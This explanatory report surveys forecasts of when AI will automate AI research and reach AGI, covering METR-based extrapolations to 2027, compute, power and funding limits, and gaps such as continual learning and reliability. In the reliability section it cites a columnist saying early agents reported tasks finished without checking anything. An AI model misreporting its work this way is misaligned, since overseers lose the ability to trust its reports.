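| Tom Davidson's toy model | Self-reinforcing software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

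The simplest method extends the growth of AI's research taste at the recent rate and assumes that AI will not speed up research any further. As an invented example, suppose AI's taste in September 2026 equals that of the median researcher and improves by four standard deviations a year on the scale of human researchers. The 99.9th-percentile researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so AI would reach that level in about nine months, in June 2027. At half that pace, it would take until spring 2028. A forecaster who accepts that progress has doubled in speed therefore has to move the date considerably earlier, even with no further acceleration. The update itself gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

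The labour uplift method extrapolates the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees report, assuming exponential growth. Staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026 and about a twelvefold gain in October, though in different surveys, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. Five more doublings would bring the gain to almost 400-fold by mid-2028. The team thinks that exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, but that the self-reports may be too optimistic. It is also hard to say what a 400-fold gain would mean.

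The third method uses an Anthropic graph of how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. The team's extrapolation reaches a SAR in late 2027, but the date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures for work that Claude "leads" (about 1% and 26%) reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same figures reaches 99% in June 2027 and 99.9% around October. A SAR would also have to do more than lead tasks under human supervision.

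Another calculation relates AI's contribution to software research, or uplift, to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If uplift was small until recently and is large now, each index point must be multiplying it by more than before, and the team extends that increase in a straight line. Suppose a point used to multiply uplift by 1.02 and now multiplies it by 1.06. Another 25 points would multiply uplift by 4.3 at the current factor, but by almost 11 if the factor rises to 1.10. The method gives December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole increase would then have happened in less time, making the trend steeper.

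In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, which puts a SAR some time in 2027. But the model assumes a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating AI research without more chips. The result therefore estimates only how fast such a singularity would unfold. In Lifland's simulations of December 2025, the probability of one was well under half if only research taste improved.

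The last method leaves the AI Futures Model and all its input distributions unchanged, but keeps only the simulations in which AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 in November 2026. Their median date for a SAR is February 2027. This is earlier than the date from the taste extrapolation because these simulations include further automation and usually start with better taste. In the median case, AI already matched the median researcher in September 2026.

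The date moves later when the team also requires a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, because this condition removes the simulations that accelerate fastest. For example, a simulation that rises from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November accelerates faster than one that rises from 1.2 to 1.7.

The authors concluded from this that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's assessment influenced them most. They published in a hurry because they considered the subject urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also called for an industry-wide pause, under which their dates would no longer apply.

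### How far the six methods support one another

Nearly all the data behind the six methods comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The taste extrapolation uses the pace that METR found at Anthropic, the filtered model uses METR's split between AI and other causes, and the other extrapolations use staff surveys or Anthropic's ratings of its own work. An unusual development at Anthropic in 2026, such as catching up with its rivals after a slow period, would make several of the methods too optimistic at once.

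The 80% share is the weakest input, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. In the 80,000 Hours newsletter piece *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. If AI caused 40% of the increase instead of 80%, the multiplier would be 2/1.6, or 1.25. The authors estimate about the same multiplier for May, so the filtered model would start half a year too far ahead.

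The taste extrapolation doesn't depend on this share. It assumes only that the pace continues, whatever the cause, so it is the most useful of the six for readers who distrust METR's attribution. But it projects most of a year ahead from only about a year of faster growth. In August Halstead had mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" (unused room for improvement in the first stage of training) as a possible reason for above-trend progress in 2026. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, and a gain of that kind might not recur.

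AI's starting level of research taste is also uncertain. Halstead cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. METR later found that models could not design a useful evaluation, which suggests weaker taste. In the invented example above, each standard deviation of lower starting taste delays the SAR by three months, so starting two deviations below the median researcher would move it from June to December 2027.

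Filtering the simulations also treats AI's part as known to be 1.7, although METR's range puts it anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model, a forecaster who trusts both should settle on a value between them. If the model's median had been 1.3 and its uncertainty as large as METR's, the combined estimate would be about 1.5. Choosing 1.7 makes sense only for someone who has largely stopped trusting the model's forecast of the current pace, yet the method still relies on that model to forecast what comes next. At most 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached that pace, and they are the ones whose inputs produce rapid acceleration.

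Except for the filtered model and Davidson's, the methods make little or no allowance for AI speeding up research further, so their dates will be too late if it does. That possibility is the main reason to take the agreement on 2027 seriously despite the shared data. Even the latest date, from the labour uplift method, is only about six months after 2027.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, came to a similar conclusion four days before the update. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her result is hardly independent confirmation, because she used METR's public report, Greenblatt helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post. She also cites Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own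 threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Data from other companies gives less support. In November, OpenAI reported that humans remained central to its research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's success rates contradict the AI Futures Project's recent updates, among other forecasts. His horizons test the level AI has reached better than they test the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. But if a SAR were only a few months away, as the filtered model's median implies, agents at a rival company would probably complete far more than 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

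### Why the August model was wrong

The authors looked for the reason in both the inputs and the structure of their model, but found no firm answer and called the analysis "highly preliminary". One of their leading candidates is how the model treats AI that is close to being an Automated Coder. The model could plausibly be wrong here. It assumes diminishing returns to coding labour, so in the model, AI that can do most of the coding speeds up research only moderately. If such AI is more useful in practice, research speeds up well before coding is fully automated.

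If AI's research taste is better than the model assumed, a SAR is closer. But if the model only underestimated the value of partial automation, AI may have delivered part of the expected acceleration early, and a SAR could be as far away as before. The filtered model gives more weight to better taste because its equations usually produce a pace of 1.7 that way, and it can't represent a cause that those equations leave out.

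### How others responded

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but thought it was too large. On thezvi, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thought that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who had ignored the companies, though the companies' claims were hard to check before METR saw the internal data.

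Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who worry about AI takeover still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. It quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought METR's report "is missing too much" because of the redactions. Cotra, despite her alarm, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

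Mowshowitz considers his disagreement with the AI Futures Project fairly small. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nobody had something close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Together with his figure of somewhat under 50% for 2027, this suggests his median is in 2028, about a year after the team's.

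## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

The forecasts of November 2026 extend trends that companies have sustained by using more computing power every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). Companies also need compute to run experiments and many copies of the finished models. Supplies look sufficient for a 2027 date, but forecasts for the 2030s face a harder problem because spending cannot keep multiplying much beyond 2027.

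### AI 2027's compute forecast

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. He expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. This growth would come from chips of a given size improving 1.35-fold a year and factories making 1.65 times as much chip area each year.

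The second number depends on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year but reduced this growth rate by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He thought the supply of silicon wafers would limit production only after 2027, cutting growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to rise from about 5% to 15–20%, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

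The table compares his figures with later ones. The later figures for company spending and power come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, for Anthropic's revenue from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and for capital spending from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and datacentre companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

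| | Dean's forecast | Known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yearly chip output, 2025 to 2026 | 2.3-fold | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion at Anthropic in nine months, $17 billion of it in the third quarter |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts in OpenAI's own forecast |
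| Spending on AI datacentres, 2026 | $600 billion | $777 billion of capital spending by hyperscalers, not all for AI |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations by February 2026 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (largest known) |

Money and power have kept up with the forecast or exceeded it. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only equals its third, the company will earn about $50 billion this year. Power may be well ahead of the forecast. Dean expected AI datacentres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025 and 29 in 2026, but in January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* already compared the world's AI power capacity with New York State's peak use, which is roughly 30 gigawatts.

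Training runs are the exception. The largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, though companies may have kept larger ones secret. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from that point, a run as large as Agent-2's (2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations) would arrive in autumn 2027, more than half a year later than in the scenario.

Companies may use less of their compute for training than Dean assumed. He guessed that OpenAI used 40% of its compute in 2024 on training runs and 4% on experiments. Josh You estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute. The categories may not match, since a trial run could count as either, but the difference matters because Dean's forecast has experiment compute growing about 500-fold between 2024 and late 2027. Having more chips accounts for a 60-fold increase, and moving chips from other uses to experiments multiplies that by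 almost nine. A company that already uses most of its research compute for experiments has much less to move.

The forecast number of AI workers looks more secure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A company that had 18% of that capacity and used 6% of its share for automated research could run about 360,000 to 1.8 million agents. Dean expected 300,000 to 600,000 copies during 2027, but his copies think much faster than a person, which takes more hardware per copy.

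### Chips and power in late 2026

The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Customers also want more computing power than they can get. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a finding from May that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In the spring, Todd noted that chip rental prices had risen 30% in four months, after years of usually falling about 30% a year.

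Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, followed by Colossus 2 with 946. An undated Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts. Many of these estimates come from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

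The power record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site Epoch AI knows to be under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. A rise in the record from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in about 18 months would be slower growth, at one doubling every 16 months. A larger site could still overtake Microsoft's, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction starts. Companies can also spread one training run over several sites.

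Getting electricity to these sites is a separate problem. Projects planned at the start of 2026 could add more than 20 gigawatts worldwide, and Quartz (2026) doubts whether the wires, transformers and power stations will be ready. Virginia's regulator now makes large new customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, which discourages speculative requests. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* considers power unlikely to limit AI before 2028, and any later shortage solvable with batteries, solar panels and gas generators that don't need a grid connection.

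Dean may have underestimated how much chip factories would limit growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that AI would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 now assumes slower growth, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. It says this matches the AI Futures Project's own unpublished work.

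### Who pays

The 435 gigawatts would also be hard to pay for. Starting from Dean's 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the world would have to add 373 gigawatts in three years. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $14 trillion, or $4.7 trillion a year. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart is that hyperscalers will spend $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, enough for about 30 gigawatts a year.

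That flat line may be too low for 2028, as analysts' early forecast for 2026 seems to have been. In January 2026, they expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, and by July they expected $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026).

But the companies' spending is growing faster than the cash their businesses generate. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* gives Epoch AI's figures for five of them. Their infrastructure spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%, so spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to use reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. The five companies accounted for 30% of capital spending in the S&P 500 in 2025, and analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expect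 their share to reach 52% by 2028.

Investors will keep paying only if AI companies' revenue keeps rising. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 1.5-fold between the second and third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. At 1.5-fold a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending, which is growing fourfold.

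Anthropic has less room to slow down than those numbers suggest. It has signed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), however, cites Anthropic's buildout as evidence that financing probably won't be the first limit on compute growth.

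### Why spending has to slow

Suppose the cost of the largest training run multiplies by *g* every year. If a run costs *C* today, the number of years until it costs a share *s* of national output *Y* is

ln(sY/C) / ln g

Training Grok 4 took about 350 million H100-hours if each chip ran at 40% of its maximum speed. At $2 an hour, roughly the rental price Todd gives, that would cost about $0.7 billion. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of a training run grows 3.6-fold a year. The table starts from mid-2025 and holds US GDP at $30 trillion.

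| Yearly growth in the cost of a run | 1% of output | 10% of output | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (compute grows 5-fold) | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 2.9-fold (compute grows 4-fold) | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2-fold (compute grows 2.8-fold) | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 |

For comparison, all hyperscaler capital spending in 2026 is about 2.6% of American output. One training run might conceivably cost 1%, but it's hard to see anyone spending 10% unless AI had already made the economy far larger. The starting cost makes little difference. If Grok 4 really cost ten times as much, the dates in the first row would come less than two years earlier.

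Physical limits may constrain growth first. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, were likely to be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if they grow fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if they grow fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that growth could feasibly continue on existing trends until 2030, although regulation, a supply shortage or a change in investors' mood could end it sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the leading machine of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, four times as much power as the Wisconsin site.

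Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects trouble earlier. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning began as a small addition to the cost of training. He thought companies could increase it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. Suppose pretraining costs $1 billion and reinforcement learning costs $100 million. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from $1.1 billion to $2 billion, but a second tenfold increase raises it to $11 billion. Companies therefore can't keep getting large gains as cheaply as they have been for many more steps.

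Ord predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR found that Anthropic instead sped up in 2026, which counts against his prediction for that year. His prediction for 2027 and later is still open.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Companies would then need another 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling they have done in the six years or so since ChatGPT. Natural text to train on would run out at about the time the slowdown begins.

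### What a slowdown does to a forecast

If AGI depends on reaching some unknown level of effective compute, slower growth lowers the chance of AGI in any given year, because AI passes through fewer of the possible levels than it would under fast growth.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 15% chance of AGI if it hasn't already arrived. Until the end of 2030, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. From 2031, spending is level, and effective compute grows only through better algorithms and cheaper chips. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* puts those gains at threefold and 1.4-fold a year, or 4.2-fold together.

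| | Yearly chance of AGI | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from the end of 2026 | 17% | August 2030 |
| Seen from the end of 2030, with no AGI yet | 10% | Late 2037 |
| The same, but algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year | 5% | Early 2044 |

If four years pass without AGI, the median moves later by more than seven years, or by more than thirteen in the last row. It would have moved by exactly four if inputs had kept growing at the old rate. A forecaster can therefore give even odds of AGI by 2030 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, reasonably change the forecast to the late 2030s or 2040s, even without learning anything bad about AI itself. This helps explain why many forecasts have an early mode and a long tail.

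### Progress without ever more hardware

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses the 4.2-fold figure to argue against a long stall in AI progress. Even if AI's share of national output stopped rising, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years, bringing large gains in the 2030s.

The supply of chips would also keep growing if spending stayed level, because companies would go on buying new and better ones. Dean expected the world to make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, bringing the total stock to 100 million. If spending then stayed level and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year, the stock would grow about 1.8-fold to 184 million in 2028 and 1.6-fold to 302 million in 2029, ignoring old chips that wear out.

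Better software lets the same chips do more work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI researchers a company can run could therefore keep rising quickly after its datacentre construction slows.

The threefold improvement in algorithms is the weak point, because researchers achieved it while their compute for experiments was growing rapidly. If progress in algorithms is limited by experiments, a slowdown in hardware would slow it too, unless automated researchers compensated, as they do in AI 2027. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration gives some support to that possibility. But Anthropic was still increasing its compute spending fourfold a year at the time, so nobody has yet seen how fast a leading company progresses when its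 hardware stops growing.

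## Abilities that current systems may lack, and slow adoption

More chips and better algorithms bring AGI closer only if they also give AI the abilities it still lacks, and some researchers doubt that they will. They think AI could keep completing longer tasks and scoring higher on tests and still be unable to do things any new employee can do, such as learning from last week's mistakes. If they are right, a forecaster could extend every trend correctly and be wrong about when AGI arrives.

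### The AAAI survey

A widely quoted figure for this view comes from a survey for the March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. About two-thirds of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

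The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and just over 55% chose reasoning, while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If 55% answered the AGI question, the sceptics would number about 200, or 42% of the sample.

The question also leaves out most of what a forecaster needs. Respondents weren't asked for a year or a probability, and "unlikely" could mean 5% to one person and 30% to another. "Current AI approaches" wasn't defined, so they had to decide whether a language model with a new kind of memory would count. They also weren't asked how soon researchers might find whatever is missing. Hassabis leans towards thinking that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, which probably puts him with the 76%, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. The respondents' expertise is a reason to take their doubts seriously, but as *Artificial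 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning, and an understanding of the physical world. This list is more useful than the 76% figure because an outsider can check whether AI has acquired each ability.

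### Learning on the job

A company trains a model, fixes its weights, and releases it. After that, whatever the model works out during a task exists only in the text it is processing. A person who has done a job for six months is usually much better at it than on the first day, but a copy of a model gains nothing from those six months unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again.

In June 2025, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, and made this his main reason for expecting AGI later than many of his podcast guests did. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast, and concluded that it was hard to get normal human work out of the models.

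Patel (2025) added a new argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon pick up such skills by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once for every copy of a model than to let each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. A company might also pay for training environments because it needs a product to sell this year, even if it expects models to learn for themselves in two years.

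Others reply that automated researchers could work out how to give AI this ability, which is roughly what AI 2027 predicts they will do for research taste. Patel found it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. But researchers can build a machine with an ability they lack, as people did with aeroplanes. His argument is stronger against full automation of research, because a researcher that forgets every failed experiment will waste a lot of computing power.

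Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to build agents that work like an employee or an intern. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of his reasons, which was that an agent doesn't remember what you tell it. Two months later he tried the newest coding agents and wrote that they were "dramatically" changing his profession, according to *Daily AI Report from D.C.* (Twyman). He had clearly changed his mind about coding, but not necessarily about the ten-year estimate, because the agents still forgot things. By November 2026, Patel had moved his own date earlier, to 2030.

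Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and he still listed it among unsolved problems in an April interview, which Tom's Guide summarises.

If learning on the job needs a breakthrough, trends in task length are little help in predicting when it will come. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes Kokotajlo as estimating perhaps an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At a constant 8% a year, the chance of a breakthrough would be 22% within three years and would reach 50% after a little over eight. If AI made the search twice as fast, the chance would reach 50% after about four years.

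Researchers could test Patel's objection directly by leaving one copy of a model in a job for three months, then giving it and a fresh copy the same new assignments. If the experienced copy did far better, without engineers having retrained it for that job, the objection would no longer apply.

### Lasting memory

A model's working memory is its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second would fill a window of a million tokens in about five and a half hours. Software then has to shorten or drop older text, and important details can get lost.

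Henning's *Continual Learning* discusses a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with an average person on a range of cognitive abilities. AI had made real progress on many of these abilities but effectively none on storing long-term memories. Henning thinks this gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive.

Whether the gap matters that much depends on whether external notes count as memory. Agents can save notes to files and search them later, much as people use diaries and databases. Notes work well for facts such as a client's address, but less well for skills. People don't learn to judge a research proposal by rereading a list of earlier mistakes. Hassabis wants systems that store only what is important, as he says the brain does, instead of relying on ever longer context windows. If an agent could run a project for several months without a person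 maintaining its notes, and still use a minor remark from the first week, that would be good evidence that AI no longer lacks lasting memory.

### Reliability

Small error rates become large ones over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any single mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Language models make such mistakes partly because their training rewards plausible text, even when it is false.

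In a public discussion in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis complained that the same systems win gold medals at mathematics olympiads and get elementary mathematics wrong. He said people aren't uneven in this way, because an expert doesn't fail at trivial problems in their own subject (Business Standard, *Modern systems good but inconsistent*, 2026). Unreliability has been Gary Marcus's main complaint for years. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he acknowledged an argument that things are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

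An agent can lower its error rate by checking its work. If the agent in the example catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. The checking can come from ordinary software around the model, known as a harness, which runs the model's commands, manages its memory and permissions, and can require tests to pass before a job counts as finished. A columnist who builds such systems for companies writes in Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would get lost. According to the columnist, it would report that it had finished without checking anything, or lose track of the middle of a long job, and rules outside the model corrected these failures.

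Marcus considers this a vindication. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that all the companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, while still telling the public that they only make models bigger. He calls this approach neurosymbolic AI and had recommended it in 2022. The code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, ran to more than 500,000 lines. One study classed 98.4% of it as infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model generates a request and the program carries it out. Marcus counts such code as a symbolic technique. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered a question on human-level reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system capable of it.

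The 98.4% figure measures lines of code, not how much of the thinking that code does, and a harness without a model can't write software. Marcus may still be right that networks alone are not enough. But forecasters are predicting when the whole system will have certain abilities, and a weakness that companies can fix with ordinary code will delay AGI less than one that needs a new theory.

Data on how reliably agents do real work would settle more than this dispute about credit. By Naam's reading, agents at OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks that take minutes. If they reached the same rate on tasks that take several hours, and researchers had not picked those tasks for being easy, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's view.

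### Generalising to new problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a system can become skilled by training on enough examples. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

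Chollet's tests are meant to measure this. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* repeated the test's billing as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark". By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models.

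These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 essay, that language models have made no progress on generalisation or five other problems. The scores come from hidden puzzles and games, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have practised on thousands of similar ones. AI systems initially scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 even though ARC-AGI-2 scores had already risen substantially, which suggests that skill at one kind of puzzle carried over poorly to the next. A high score on an entirely new kind of test when it is first released would be better evidence against Chollet's view than another steep rise in scores after release.

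High scores on such puzzles don't require general intelligence either. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules fitting the examples. It solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They see this as a sign that symbolic reasoning has more to offer, but the program is not close to doing a person's job.

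GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 the same day, using features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Nearly all of its failures without those features therefore seem to have come from how the system kept track of what it had seen, which engineers could fix outside the model. But what a model works out in one of these games stays in its context and never reaches its weights. A perfect score can't show whether AI remembers anything months later, improves at a job, or works reliably when no program can confirm that it has succeeded.

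Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of novelty because they have no published solutions to copy. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, with an average budget of three hours of its most expensive kind of computing per problem. His newsletter of 26 November, *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If these results hold up, AI can do much more than rearrange known solutions, at least where a computer can check each step.

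Hassabis had already said in January 2026 that solving any number of such problems would not satisfy him, because finding a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one. He proposes an "Einstein test", which the Free Press Journal describes as training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), citing the same magazine profile, instead gives 1901 as the cutoff and Einstein's 1905 discoveries as the target. Passing either version would be very strong evidence of invention. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than training a modern model requires, and almost no physicists of the time made these discoveries either.

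### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack the internal model of the world that people use to predict the effects of their actions. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French business magazine Alliancy.

The AAAI report's chapter on AI with a body explains why text might not be enough. Writers leave out whatever they assume everyone knows, such as what happens to a full cup when someone tilts it. Videos help only partly, because a viewer sees which events go together but can't intervene to find out which causes the other. The panel thinks a body is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning causes this way, and it sees no fundamental obstacle to robots with human-level abilities.

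Patel links the problem to learning. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet companies have to go into what he describes as a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. A robot that learned an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home from a few demonstrations would answer both Patel's and LeCun's objections.

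This gap affects some forecasts much more than others. Hassabis includes physical skill in his definition of AGI, so the gap could delay his date. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, and a superhuman AI researcher doesn't need physical skill. An agent doing AI research can also learn about causes without a body, because it can run experiments in software and observe the results.

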